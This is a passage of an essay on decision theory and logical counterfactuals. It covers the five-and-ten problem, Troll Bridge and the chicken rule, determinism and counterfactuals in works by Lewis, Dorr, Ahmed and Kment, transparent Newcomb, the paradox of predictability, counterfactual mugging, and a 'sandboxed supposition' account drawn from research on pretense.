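Yet rejecting the chicken rule would be a severe response to Troll Bridge. Without the rule, a proof that the agent won't take an action can become its reason not to take it. The spurious proofs then return, and a proof-searching agent can go wrong even in a simple choice between a 5 dollar bill and a 10. An agent with the rule needs a troll to lead it astray, and Demski considers spurious proofs a much more common danger. Some replacements for the rule are also vulnerable to Troll Bridge. Eisenstat first aimed the example at one of them, which judges suppositions by the lengths of proofs.

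## The second way out is not to know the world fully

The second way out relies on the agent's ignorance of facts outside its program, such as its next observation or the details of the past. An option is open if taking it is consistent with everything the agent knows. Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, defend this idea for people who believe that the past and the laws of nature determine all their choices. These people don't know which choice the past and the laws determine, so they can coherently treat each option as open.

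One clear advantage of this proposal over limited self-knowledge is that the agent can be logically omniscient. It is unsure only of ordinary facts, such as tomorrow's weather, which ordinary probability theory can handle.

### When the agent makes its observation

Take the program that carries an umbrella only when the forecast is for rain. Suppose that rain is as likely as not, that the forecast is always right, and that the agent values the possible days as follows:

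| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the umbrella | 6 | 9 |
| Leaves it at home | 0 | 10 |

Before reading the forecast, the agent gives each action a probability of 1/2, so it can condition on either without dividing by zero. But conditioning on an action also changes its beliefs about the weather. If it conditions on taking the umbrella, it concludes that the day will be rainy, worth 6. If it conditions on leaving the umbrella at home, it concludes that the day will be dry, worth 10, so leaving it looks better. Yet an agent that always left the umbrella at home would average 5, while the program's own rule averages 8.

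Once the agent reads that rain is coming, it can no longer make this mistake. But its program and the forecast entail that it takes the umbrella, so leaving the umbrella at home has probability 0, and conditioning on leaving it gives no answer. Conditioning can therefore compare the two options only while the agent lacks the information it needs to choose well.

The agent could instead choose a policy before it sees the forecast. It would compare "take the umbrella only if the forecast is for rain" with the alternatives and find that this policy is best. However, choosing a policy is also an action. If the agent knows the procedure by which it chooses policies, and that procedure needs no further input, it can deduce which policy it will choose. The five-and-ten problem has this difficulty from the start, because neither A nor U takes any input. An agent that knows both programs is not missing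 any fact about the world that could stop it from deducing its action.

### The past, the laws and the choice

Under determinism, the complete state of the world at any time, together with the laws of nature, entails everything that happens later, including every choice. Nobody knows that complete state, so in practice people's options stay open in the sense above. But to compare her options, a person has to suppose in turn that she takes each one, and only one of these suppositions is compatible with the actual past and laws.

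Dorr (2016), in *Against Counterfactual Miracles*, brings out the clash with a simple example. Suppose that you didn't blink at a certain moment. Three claims about what would have happened if you had blinked seem true:

- The distant past would have been the same.
- The laws of nature would still have held.
- Anything that follows from what would have been true would also have been true.

If determinism is true and you didn't blink just now, the distant past and the laws of nature entail that you didn't. So if we hold the past and the laws fixed, we have to say that if you had blinked, you wouldn't have blinked. Schwarz's 2014 blog post *Decision-making under determinism* explains the difficulty in terms of control. We have no causal control over the past or the laws, so it seems we should hold both fixed when we evaluate our options, but together they entail what we do.

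David Lewis gave up the second claim. In his theory, a counterfactual is true if its "then" part holds in the possible worlds most similar to ours in which its "if" part holds. When the "if" part describes an ordinary action that nobody took, those worlds match ours until shortly before the action. Then a small miracle occurs, a local event that breaks our laws. For example, a neuron fires that didn't fire in our world, and a man presses a button he didn't press in ours. After that, everything follows our laws again. This suits CDT, because the past, including any prediction someone has already made, stays the same whichever action the agent supposes.

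But small miracles have odd consequences for the laws. McNamara's *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism* (2024) repeats Dorr's example of Frank, a philosopher who has spent his career defending a deterministic law that is in fact true. On Lewis's theory, if someone had put a glass of water on Frank's lectern, a small miracle would have happened first, and the law would have been false. The theory therefore implies that Frank's career would have rested on a mistake if someone had given him some water, which sounds absurd.

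Dorr gives up the first claim instead. On his view, if Frank had got his water, the laws would have been the same and the past would have differed all the way back, though only in microscopic detail. Williamson and Sandgren (2021), in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, find it strange to say that the early universe would have been different if someone had dropped a cup. They report Dorr's answer that the differences concern highly specific facts that people rarely care about, such as the exact arrangement of atoms. This is a reasonable defence of Dorr's view as an account of how we talk, but it helps less in decision theory, where someone can offer a bet on the exact arrangement of atoms.

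The philosopher Dmitri Gallow gives up the third claim, which is the least tempting to reject. On his theory, the laws would have been the same and so would the initial state of the universe, but it doesn't follow that both would have been the same together. Schwarz objects in *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking* that an agent using this theory would accept a bet on the laws and a separate bet on the initial state, but have no view about a single bet that depends on both.

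### A bet on the distant past

The philosopher Arif Ahmed turned the clash into a decision problem. In his *Causal Decision Theory is false*, Billy offers Suzie two bets on a proposition P, and she chooses between them by raising or lowering her hand. P is the proposition that the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, together with the actual laws of nature, determines that she now lowers her hand. Suzie is certain of determinism. Her payoffs in dollars are:

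| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raises her hand | 10 | −1 |
| Lowers her hand | 1 | −10 |

Nothing Suzie does now affects the state of the world so long ago, so a follower of CDT uses the same probability p for P when evaluating both options. Raising her hand is worth 10p − (1 − p), or 11p − 1. Lowering it is worth p − 10(1 − p), or 11p − 10. Raising is therefore better by 9 dollars, whatever p is. But Suzie knows that if she raises her hand, P is false and she loses a dollar, and that if she lowers it, P is true and she gains a dollar. If she follows CDT, she chooses a certain loss over a certain gain, because raising her hand would pay 10 dollars only if the laws of nature failed.

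Suzie faces the paradox even though she knows no details about 10 million BC and hasn't deduced what she will do. She can give P a probability of one half, and both actions are consistent with all her beliefs. The paradox requires only a proposition about the past that is true if she takes one action and false if she takes the other, and determinism guarantees that there is one. A program that knows its code but not its input can face the same bet, with the input in place of the past and the code in place of the laws. The program bets on whether its input makes it lower its hand.

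Conditioning would give Suzie the right answer here, since she would compare −1 with 1. But conditioning also made leaving the umbrella at home look best. An agent that doesn't know the world fully can suppose each action without contradiction, but it still has to decide which of its other beliefs to keep.

The bet has the same structure as Newcomb's problem, where many philosophers take both boxes, but with the distant past as the predictor. Ahmed replies that everyone he asked about Suzie, in seminars and in pubs, thought she should lower her hand, including the defenders of CDT. But Schwarz, in *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)*, leans towards raising it, and thinks the wording of the bet misleads people. If P only means that the past causes Suzie to lower her hand, she can make P false by raising it. If Billy settles the bet by watching her hand, the payoff depends on her hand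 and not on the past. In either case, CDT agrees that she should lower it. For a fair test, P should be a long list of possible ancient states of the world, with no mention of her hand.

Schwarz's point weakens the evidence from the pubs, where few people can have had such a list in mind. But it doesn't remove the certain loss, as long as Suzie is certain of the laws and knows that the list contains exactly the states that lead her to lower her hand.

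Another response is that Suzie has no real decision to make. Jim Joyce argues that if the past and the laws settle what someone does, she could not have done better, so decision theory has no advice to give. Sandgren and Williamson reply with a case in which an agent has three options and each possible state of the world rules out exactly one, so she always has a real choice between the other two. The first option pays 100 in the state that rules it out and nothing in the others. The second and third each pay 10 in every state that allows them. Nobody should take the first option, but CDT recommends it if the state that rules it out is likely enough. Joyce's response doesn't explain what is wrong with that advice, because the agent does have a decision to make.

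Giving up determinism doesn't fully remove the problem either. Ahmed describes a second pair of bets, on a past condition Q that matches Suzie's action only 80% of the time. Raising her hand pays 3 dollars if Q holds and costs 1 otherwise, and lowering it pays 1 if Q holds and costs 3 otherwise. If Q holds in 20% of the cases in which she raises her hand and 80% of those in which she lowers it, raising loses 20 cents on average and lowering gains 20 cents. CDT still favours raising, because it is 2 dollars better than lowering whether or not Q holds. Defenders of CDT may be happier with this result, because the case is very close to Newcomb's problem with a fallible predictor.

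### A bet on the laws

In another of Ahmed's cases, a scientist is almost certain that a deterministic system of laws, L, is true. She has to endorse or deny L at the end of a paper, and cares only about being right. Clearly she should endorse it. But under CDT, with Lewis's small miracles, she compares what would happen in each case:

| | If she endorsed L | If she denied L |
|---|---|---|
| L is true and she endorses it | she would be right | she would be right |
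| L is true and she denies it | she would be wrong | she would be wrong |
| L would be false either way | she would be wrong | she would be right |

In the first row, she could have denied L only after a small miracle, which would have made L false and her denial correct. In the second row, she could have endorsed L only after a miracle, which would have made her endorsement wrong. Endorsing L never does better than denying it, and in the third row it does worse. So if she gives the third row any probability at all, she should deny L, however strong her evidence for it. Schwarz isn't troubled by the bet on the past but considers this bet a real challenge.

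With Dorr's counterfactuals, L stays true whatever the scientist does, so she endorses it. They also lead Suzie to lower her hand, because P would then have been true all along. But Williamson and Sandgren change the case so that it concerns history instead of laws. A scientist who believes in determinism has excellent evidence that the universe was once in an exact state H, and must endorse or deny H. If she had answered differently, the past would have been slightly different and H would have been false. The table above then applies with H in place of L, and she may deny something she is nearly sure of.

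McNamara lets the context determine what stays fixed. When the question at issue is whether L is true, the worlds that count as most similar to ours are those where the answer is the same, so a scientist who imagines denying L imagines denying a truth. McNamara argues that this approach handles both of Ahmed's cases. It fits how people understand counterfactuals, but a programmer would also need an exact rule for which question is at issue in each decision.

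### Why one kind of theory can't pass both tests

Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, proves that a large class of theories must fail in some cases. In these theories, an option's value is its expected value on the supposition that the agent takes it. EDT and the standard versions of CDT belong to this class and differ only in how they calculate probabilities under a supposition.

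Elga's agent can raise her hand or keep it down. D is a deterministic theory that she thinks is probably true, and H is the proposition that D and the state of the world in 1900 together entail that she raises her hand. In the first problem, she endorses D by raising her hand and denies it by keeping her hand down, and she wants to be right. In the second, she badly wants H to be true and slightly prefers to keep her hand down. A causal theorist would have her raise her hand in the first problem and keep it down in the second, because she can't affect H.

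1. She keeps her hand down in the second problem, however much she wants H, only if H is no more probable on the supposition that she raises her hand than on the supposition that she keeps it down.
2. If she raises her hand and D is true, H must be true. So, supposing that she raises it, D is at most as probable as H.
3. If she keeps it down and H is true, D must be false. So, supposing that she keeps it down, H is at most as probable as the falsehood of D.
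4. Therefore, the probability of D if she raises her hand is no greater than the probability that D is false if she keeps it down.
5. These are her chances of being right in the first problem. Endorsing D is never better than denying it.

A theory of this kind therefore can't give the causal theorist's answer in both problems. Fusco (2023) defends CDT by questioning whether the agent must start from the same beliefs in both. Under CDT, an agent can evaluate her options differently as she becomes more confident about which one she will take. Fusco treats the laws as a kind of predictor of that choice.

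### Supposing only what the past allows

In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment (2023) gives up causal reasoning in some cases. The agent holds fixed every fact that her decision doesn't causally affect, including the whole past and the laws. She then evaluates each option on the assumption that these facts allow it. If the past and the laws permit Suzie to raise her hand, P is false and she loses a dollar by raising it. If they permit her to lower it, P is true and she gains a dollar by lowering it, so she lowers it.

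In the bet on the laws, the value of endorsing L is the probability that L is true, given that endorsing it is possible. This is usually close to the plain probability of L, so the scientist endorses it. But Kment describes an exception, in which she gives these probabilities to three possibilities:

- 60%: L is true, and the past determines that she denies it.
- 10%: L is true, and the past determines that she endorses it.
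- 30%: L is false, and the true laws leave both options possible.

The last two cases, where she can endorse L, have a combined probability of 0.4, and L is true in a quarter of that (0.1). The first and third, where she can deny L, have a combined probability of 0.9, and L is false in a third of that (0.3). On Kment's theory, she should therefore deny L, although she thinks it 70% likely. Kment finds this plausible on reflection, but it is hard to agree. In the example, she endorses L one time in seven when the laws leave her answer open, which makes L 70% likely whichever answer she gives. People in her position are therefore right 70% of the time when they endorse L and 30% of the time when they deny it.

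Newcomb's problem raises a different objection. Suppose the predictor is 99% reliable and the agent thinks the million is as likely to be there as not. If she is certain that the past leaves some chance of either choice, even one in ten thousand, Kment's theory gives the same values as CDT, $500,000 for taking one box and $501,000 for taking both. If she becomes certain that the past leaves no such chance, it gives the same values as EDT, which are $990,000 and $11,000. Kment replies that the probability of the million, given that taking one box is possible, also jumps, from 0.5 to 0.99. This explains where the change in values comes from, but someone who thinks a chance of one in ten thousand shouldn't matter this much will object to the jump in the conditional probability too.

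### Crossing out what would break the laws

Sandgren and Williamson keep more of CDT. In their theory, the agent first crosses out every outcome that she knows would break the actual laws. For each option, she then rescales the probabilities of the remaining states so that they add up to 1, and calculates as in CDT. Suzie crosses out winning 10 dollars and losing 10 dollars. Raising her hand is then worth −1 and lowering it is worth 1. In an ordinary Newcomb's problem, the agent knows of no outcome that would break the laws, so she crosses nothing out and takes both boxes. Solomon, in *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*, doubts that the theory recommends both boxes in every version of the problem.

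In Kment's counterexample, an agent must raise or lower her hand, and someone tossed a coin yesterday with a 60% chance of tails. Raising her hand wins a dollar if P is true or the coin landed heads. Lowering it wins a dollar if P is true and the coin landed tails. Whichever she does, she could win or lose without breaking the laws, so she crosses nothing out. If P has probability p, raising is worth 0.6p + 0.4 and lowering is worth 0.6p, so she raises her hand. But P is false if she raises it, so she then wins only on heads, a 40% chance. If she lowers it, P is true and she wins on tails, a 60% chance. Crossing out whole outcomes is too crude when an outcome can come about in two ways and only one of them is lawful. Kment's theory gets this case right.

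The crossing-out rule also has no effect on the scientist's bet, because she doesn't know which answer L determines. Williamson and Sandgren therefore add a second repair, which can take either of two forms. One allows impossible worlds, in which the past and the laws are the same as ours but the agent does what they rule out. The other treats the bet as being about the actual world's laws, even when she supposes a world with different ones. Either way, she endorses L. Kment objects that the two bets then need unrelated repairs.

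Sandgren and Williamson also leave open how sure the agent must be that an outcome would break the laws before she crosses it out. They consider requiring certainty, a high probability or knowledge. If Suzie is only 99% sure that P and her action go together, she should raise her hand if certainty is required, but lower it if a high probability below 99% is enough.

Both theories still depend on the agent's ignorance. Suppose she learns enough about the past to deduce that she will take the 5-dollar bill. In Kment's theory, the assumption that she can take the 10 now has probability 0, so the value of taking the 10 is undefined again. In Sandgren and Williamson's theory, she crosses out every outcome in which she takes the 10. Their rule forbids any option with no outcomes left, so she may take only the 5 because she has deduced that she will take it.

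## What to do when a prediction of one's choice is already known

An agent that knows neither its own program nor the past can still learn what it will do if someone tells it. The informant might have read the agent's code, or watched it make the same choice many times. If the agent is certain that the informant is right that it will take the 5, it assigns probability 0 to taking the 10, just as if it had worked out its own output. Limited self-knowledge and limited knowledge of the world then both fail, because each requires the untaken action to be possible as far as the agent knows.

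A prediction causes less trouble when the informant is reliable but not infallible. An agent that thinks the informant is right 99 times in 100 can still suppose that it takes the 10 and that the informant was wrong this time. The hard case is an agent that is certain of its choice, which can happen even without an informant.

### A million dollars in plain view

In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the player can see into both boxes. One contains $1,000. A perfect predictor has put $1,000,000 in the other if and only if it predicted that the player, on seeing the million, would take only that box. A player who sees the million can infer that she is about to take only that box, because the predictor would have left it empty for someone who would take both.

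Chris Leong argues in *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* (2019) that when an agent already knows a prediction of its choice, the question of what it should do is trivial. Only one action is consistent with what it knows, so it has no alternatives to compare. He thinks the same is true of any agent that knows itself and its surroundings completely. Even knowing that an agent maximises its utility can be enough, since that settles every choice except a tie.

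A causal decision theorist would tell her to take both boxes, because nothing she does now will remove the million and the two boxes together hold $1,001,000. EDT usually leads to the same choice in this version, because once she has seen the money, her choice is no longer evidence about whether it is there. With a perfect predictor, though, applying EDT requires conditioning on an event of probability 0.

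A commenter under Leong's post defended a different answer, with the motto "decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent". On this view, we should judge a way of deciding partly by the situations in which it lets an agent end up. The player has four possible policies:

| Policy | What she sees | What she gets |
|---|---|---|
| One box if it is full, both if it is empty | full box | $1,000,000 |
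| One box either way | full box | $1,000,000 |
| Both boxes either way | empty box | $1,000 |
| Both boxes if it is full, one if it is empty | empty box | $0 |

No policy earns $1,001,000. In the commenter's other example, a predictor cooks you dinner and serves only meals it predicts you will eat. If it serves something you dislike, you can infer that you will eat it. You should still be someone who refuses such meals, because then the predictor never serves them.

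The dinner example gives a reason to doubt that the question is trivial, because a diner who thinks "I am going to eat this, so there is nothing to decide" will keep getting bad dinners. The case for taking both boxes is also weak when the predictor is perfect. Anyone who would take both after seeing the million finds the box empty, so nobody can follow the advice. The case is stronger if the predictor is right only 99% of the time, whatever the player's policy. Some players then do see the million and take both boxes, and they leave with $1,000 more than if they had taken one. But as in the ordinary problem, players who always take both do far worse on average than players who take only the million whenever they see it.

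Some people try to reconcile the two sides by pointing out that the player might be inside the predictor's simulation, where taking one box would cause the real box to be full. Leong answers that the predictor may be able to work out the player's choice from general facts about her, without simulating her.

### Agents that defy what they are told

A player who sees the million has in effect been told a prediction of their own choice, and a stubborn player, like Askell's rebellious Bob, might do the opposite. Philosophers have discussed such agents since the 1960s as the paradox of predictability. *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability* (Rummens and Cuypers, 2009) reduces the paradox to one equation. A predictor must announce P, which is 0 or 1, and the agent then does the opposite, so a correct prediction would require P = not-P. More information and faster computers don't help the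 predictor, because the agent will make either announcement false.

The paradox doesn't refute determinism. Suppose that the predictor prints 0 whenever it can't find a correct answer. The agent then does 1. The laws and the initial state of the world fix both events, and an observer outside the world could work out both in advance. According to Rummens and Cuypers, the predictor differs from such an observer because its announcement is itself an event in the world, and here it is one of the causes of the action. They also reject Michael Scriven's 1965 conclusion that defiance reveals an essential unpredictability in human behaviour. A very simple machine can be defiant. Ismael's *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (2019) describes a box that flashes red when someone feeds it the prediction "green", and green when the prediction is "red".

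Ismael also argues that nobody inside a deterministic world could have the knowledge that the predictor is assumed to have in the paradox. In Newtonian physics, a list of past events determines the next event only together with the claim that the list is complete, because an unlisted object could always exert another force. However many facts an observer collects, they never include the fact that there are no others. This seems right about physics, but it helps little in decision theory, where a predictor needs to know only a program and its input. The paradox's wider significance is still disputed. Dorst, in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, argues that it is greater than existing solutions suggest, while Syrakos (2024), in *Free will and the paradox of predictability*, denies that the paradox supports free will.

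What the paradox does refute is the idea that a predictor can always announce its prediction and still be right. Whether it can depends on how the agent responds, as three agents facing the two bills show:

| Agent | Told "you will take the 5" | Told "you will take the 10" | Announcements that come true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defiant | takes the 10 | takes the 5 | neither |
| Compliant | takes the 5 | takes the 10 | both |
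| Steady | takes the 10 | takes the 10 | only "you will take the 10" |

The compliant agent, which Rummens and Cuypers call a fatalist, can lose 5 dollars by acting on an announcement that is true only because someone made it. The five-and-ten agent does much the same when it acts on its spurious proof. The steady agent can't lose money this way, and an honest, perfect predictor will never tell it that it will take the 5.

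Defiance also explains why the prediction in the transparent Newcomb problem usually concerns only what the player would do on seeing the million. Suppose the predictor instead filled the box if and only if it predicted that she would in fact take one box. A player who takes both boxes when she sees the million, and only the empty box when she doesn't, would falsify either prediction, so no perfect predictor could play this version with her. The usual wording avoids this problem but raises another puzzle, because a player who would take both boxes on seeing the million can never see it.

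Leong's solution is to let the predictor work out how the player would respond to an input representing a full box. A program has a definite output for that input even if no full box ever produces that input. The commenter objected that an agent can also know its action from its own reasoning, and then there may be no separate input for the predictor to vary.

### Whether foreknowledge makes trouble for CDT

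David Lewis, one of the founders of CDT, thought that foreknowledge was far more troublesome for decision theory than Newcomb's problem. Gallow, in *Decision and foreknowledge* (2022), argues that it raises no new problem for CDT. By foreknowledge he means knowledge of a future event that the event itself has caused, as when an oracle sees the future and reports it. In his formulation of CDT, the value of an action A is

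V(A) = sum over all worlds w of C(w) × D_A(w)

where C(w) is the agent's probability that w is the actual world, and D_A(w) is the value of what A would bring about if it is. The first factor contains the agent's foreknowledge. The second contains the counterfactuals, and the action's own probability doesn't appear as a denominator.

Suppose you can have either $1 or $100, and an oracle tells you that you will take the $1. Gallow says you should take the $100, because the prophecy doesn't change what you want or what each choice would bring. He distinguishes what you know from what is inevitable. For example, someone who knows he will sleep through an important meeting still has a reason to get up. If you resolve to take the $100, you will become more and more confident that the oracle was wrong or that you misremembered her words.

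In a rival theory by the philosopher Reuben Stern, the agent holds foreknowledge fixed when evaluating its options. Gallow objects that this fails even when the oracle predicts the sensible choice. If the oracle says that you will take the $100, then to evaluate taking the $1 you must suppose both that you take only the $1 and that you take only the $100, a contradiction that CDT avoids.

Other cases reveal faults in a particular account of "would". A fair coin is about to land, and you can accept a bet that wins $100 on heads and loses $50 on tails. The oracle has told you that it will land tails. If the chance that you would win is the coin's chance of heads, the bet is worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 50, or $25, so under CDT you should accept a bet you know you will lose. Gallow avoids this by holding fixed whatever your choice doesn't affect. Your betting doesn't affect the coin, so it would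 still land tails, and the bet is worth −$50.

This remedy is not available when the choice affects which coin gets tossed. In a case that Gallow calls Choosing the Chances, you must toss either a black coin, which lands heads two times in three, or a white coin, which lands tails two times in three. If you toss the black coin, you win $90 on heads and lose $90 on tails. If you toss the white coin, you neither win nor lose money. The oracle tells you that the coin you toss will land tails.

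Let b be your probability that you will toss the black coin. If you do, it lands tails and you lose $90. If you don't, the prophecy was about the white coin, so it tells you nothing about how the black one would have landed. Tossing the black coin would then have been worth 2/3 × 90 − 1/3 × 90, or $30. Therefore

V(black) = −90b + 30(1 − b) = 30 − 120b

and V(white) = 0. CDT favours the white coin if b is above 1/4 and the black coin if b is below 1/4. Suppose you are only 10% confident that you will toss the black coin. Its value is then $18, so CDT tells you to toss it. But as you come to expect that you will, its value falls below zero and the advice reverses.

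Gallow compares this with an older case in which Death has predicted whether you will go to Aleppo or Damascus, and is waiting for you there. Whichever city you expect to choose, CDT advises the other. Both cities are equally deadly, while the white coin is perfectly safe, but a predictor can also create the same payoffs as the oracle. Suppose it has made the black coin lose you $90 if it predicted that you would toss it, and worth $30 on average if it predicted that you wouldn't. The formula for V(black) is then the same as in the oracle case, although you have no news from the future.

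So Gallow is right that the problem isn't new, but it is still serious. An agent that follows CDT with b at 10% tosses the black coin, and everyone who tosses that coin after hearing a true prophecy loses $90. Gallow regards such shifting advice as a defect of CDT and has explored ways of revising the theory. He defends only what CDT implies about which option would have been better in each possible world.

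### Forgetting on purpose

If knowing too much makes a choice trivial, the agent could set some of its knowledge aside. Leong proposes erasing information until several actions are consistent with what remains, then comparing the consistent worlds. In the transparent Newcomb problem, we erase what the player will do. We must also erase the fact that the box is full, because her choice follows from it. That leaves two worlds. In one, she sees a full box, takes only that box and gets $1,000,000. In the other, she sees an empty box, takes both boxes and gets $1,000, so taking one box is better.

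Forgetting solves the five-and-ten problem just as easily. The agent forgets everything about itself except that it takes the 5 with some probability p and the 10 otherwise. Its expected payoff is 5p + 10(1 − p), which is highest when p is 0, so it takes the 10. It needs neither random exploration nor the chicken rule, which Leong describes as a trick for acting as though one had forgotten.

Deciding how much knowledge to erase is harder. Leong considers a player who faces a further choice after the boxes. If she took one box, she can then choose either $1,000 or $2,000 more. If she took both, she can choose either nothing more or $10 million. Taking both boxes is worth $10,001,000 if she will choose sensibly afterwards, but only $1,000 if she won't. Yet the knowledge that she always chooses sensibly is part of what we had to erase. Leong therefore compares policies that cover all three decisions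 together, so that each policy has a definite result. The best policy is to take both boxes and then the $10 million.

Leong's earlier post, *Logical Counterfactuals & the Cooperation Game*, describes a game that raises a deeper difficulty. Two players each choose A or B. Both get 10 if both choose A, and otherwise they get nothing. You may learn either that the other player will choose the same as you or that they will choose A. Both statements can be true of the same physical situation, but the other player's choice varies with yours only under the first. In this game, you should choose A in either case.

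Now suppose both players get 20 if both choose B. If you know only that the choices will match, B is better, by 20 to 10. If you know only that the other player will choose A, A is better, by 10 to 0. If you know both facts, only A is consistent with them, so you have to erase one to have a choice at all. Which option is better then depends on which fact you erase, and consistency gives no reason to erase one rather than the other.

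The commenter under *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* similarly objected that forgetting has too many free parameters to be much of an advance. Leong replied that his proposal was at an early stage, and that a rule for what to erase would at least produce consistent worlds. They also disagreed about who does the erasing. Leong mainly wanted a standard by which an outsider could judge an agent's decision, while the commenter wanted an agent that could judge for itself, and so couldn't rely on a theorist to select the facts it should forget.

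### Paying for a coin that landed the other way

One systematic way to forget is to choose a policy as if one had not yet observed anything, and then to follow it whatever one observes. Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) shows that this can cost money. Omega, a perfectly honest and reliable predictor that you will never meet again, tells you that it tossed a fair coin, which landed tails, and asks you for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, provided that it predicted you would pay on tails.

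Before the toss, a policy of paying was worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100, or $4,950, and a policy of refusing was worth nothing. After the toss, paying only loses you $100. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, agents following CDT or EDT refuse, while agents following updateless decision theory pay.

Unlike the player who sees the million, you know of nothing that rules out either action, so this case separates policy choice from the problem of impossible options. Forgetting creates the reason to pay, which many people find hard to accept because the money buys a benefit in a world they know isn't theirs. The reason looks better in a symmetrical version, where Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands, then gives you $10,000 if you would also have paid had it landed the other way. Those who pay always end up with $9,900, while those who refuse get nothing.

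One reader of Nesov's post imagined an opposite predictor, "No-mega", which gives $10,000 to people who would refuse Omega. If you will meet No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise, a policy of paying Omega is worth $4,950(1 − p) and a policy of refusing is worth $10,000p. Paying is then better only if p is below about one third. The best policy therefore depends on the probabilities one had before meeting either predictor, though this doesn't refute policy choice. Nesov's defenders replied that Omega has turned up, while No-mega is only a possibility. An agent that chooses its policy from its earlier beliefs can't make full use of that reply, because Omega's arrival is itself a later observation.

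In *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*, also from 2009, Nesov replaces the coin with a digit of π. Omega tells you that the 10,000th decimal digit is 8 and asks for $100 because the digit is even. If it had been odd, Omega would have given you $10,000, provided you would pay when it is even. The world in which you profit is now impossible, as you can check by calculating the digit.

*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012) gives an argument for paying anyway. Suppose that an AI must write a program that will face this offer about a digit that the program will be able to calculate but the AI can't yet. Any winnings go to the AI, which only has to decide whether the program pays when the digit is even. If the program pays, the AI has in effect accepted a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. The AI considers the two equally likely,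 so it accepts. The finished program must then pay $100 even when it has a proof that the digit is even, although it knows that a world in which the digit is odd is as impossible as one in which 2 + 2 = 5.

One reader objected that such an offer isn't well defined. If the digit is odd, Omega must determine what the program would do after verifying that the digit is even, but a program that checks will find that it is odd. Nesov's Omega avoids this problem by finding the part of the program that calculates whether the digit is odd, replacing it with the answer "no", and running the result. This works if the program's knowledge of the digit comes from one identifiable place. A commenter asked what Omega would do if the offer depended on whether 1 is even, and concluded that the answer would be more or less arbitrary. Nesov granted that the knowledge that 1 is odd is spread much more widely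 through a mind and would be harder to replace, but he thought the same idea still applied.

Forgetting the digit for good would also be a mistake. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013) suggests that an agent should pay in the π version of the mugging, yet calculate the digit if someone offers it an ordinary bet. Suppose the bet uses the amounts above, so that the agent wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. Accepting without calculating is worth $4,950 on average, while calculating first and accepting only when the digit is odd is worth $5,000. In the mugging, an agent that calculates and refuses to pay when the digit is even gets nothing whether the digit is odd or even, so using the same knowledge costs it $4,950 on average.

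The agent therefore can't decide once and for all which facts to erase. It has to consider how others respond to its use of each fact, which requires another set of counterfactuals. It also needs initial probabilities for mathematical facts, and the workshop notes suggest that it should inherit them from creators who couldn't calculate those facts. But a creator who already knew that the digit was even would have built an agent that refuses to pay. If two people built the agent together and only one of them had looked up the digit, the proposal doesn't settle whether the agent should pay.

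## The third way out is to suppose an action without believing it

An agent that knows which action it will take can think about the others without forgetting what it knows. A driver can be certain that she won't steer into an oncoming lorry and still know what would happen if she did. She can suppose the crash without doubting what she knows about herself or the road, and without believing, even briefly, that it will happen.

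Sandboxed supposition gives a program the same ability. The name comes from computing, where a sandbox is a closed environment for running code that must not affect the rest of the system. To evaluate an action, the agent does the following:

1. It copies some of its beliefs into a temporary model.
2. It removes from the copy whatever rules the action out.
3. It adds the action to the copy.
4. It works out what follows there, and how much the result is worth.
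5. It records that value next to the action and deletes the model.

Suppose the agent facing the two bills has worked out that it will take the 10. To evaluate the 5, it copies the world program U into a temporary model, leaves out its own code and the belief that A() = 10, and adds A() = 5. It derives U() = 5 and records a value of 5. It evaluates the 10 in the same way, gets a value of 10, and so takes the 10. Wrongly believing that it would take the 5 would not have changed either value, so it would still have taken the 10.

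The agent must take only the value of U() from the model. If it also came to believe "A() = 5", this would contradict its belief that A() = 10, and it could then prove anything. Returning the value as a number in a table is also safer than returning a sentence such as "if A() = 5 then U() = 5", because the agent's theorem prover can't use a table entry as a premise.

Supposing an action differs from revising one's beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) describes belief revision as the study of how a rational agent should change its beliefs when it learns something inconsistent with them, and notes that its formal structures parallel those used for counterfactuals. But a revised belief lasts. An agent that came to believe it had taken the 5 would expect to own 5 dollars afterwards, and would look for an explanation, such as a hardware fault. Conditioning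 doesn't last, but it has no equivalent of step 2. It keeps everything the agent is certain of, so it fails when those certainties exclude the action. Supposing also differs from self-deception. An agent that had convinced itself it would take the 5 might refuse a good bet on the 10, but one that only supposes taking the 5 has no reason to refuse.

### How people pretend

People seem to have something like a sandbox, and even two-year-olds can draw sensible conclusions from something they don't believe. In an experiment by the psychologist Alan Leslie, a child and an adult pretend to fill two toy cups with tea. The adult turns one cup upside down, shakes it and puts it back. When asked to point to the empty cup, two-year-olds choose the one the adult turned over, although both cups were empty all along.

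Nichols and Stich's *A Cognitive Theory of Pretense* explains this with a separate mental store, the Possible World Box. Pretence begins when a premise, such as "we are having a tea party", enters the box. The pretender's beliefs go in too, but a mechanism called the UpDater alters or filters out those that clash with the premise. The ordinary inference mechanism then works on the box's contents just as it works on beliefs. For example, a student pretending to be a cashier correctly gave $15.15 in change from $20 for a $4.85 meal.

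People who pretend something don't come to believe it, which Nichols and Stich call "cognitive quarantine". A child who pretends to talk to her father on a banana does not later think that she talked to him. She does gain a conditional belief about what would be the case if the premise were true, and this belief guides her behaviour. One adult, asked to pretend that she had heard a suspicious noise in the basement, picked up a real telephone and dialled 911, but she knew throughout that there was no burglar and made sure the call didn't go through.

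Pretending and counterfactual reasoning may well use the same abilities. *A plausible role of imagination in pretend play* builds on a proposal by the psychologists Weisberg and Gopnik that in both activities people disengage from current reality, infer what would follow in an alternative, and keep the alternative separate from reality.

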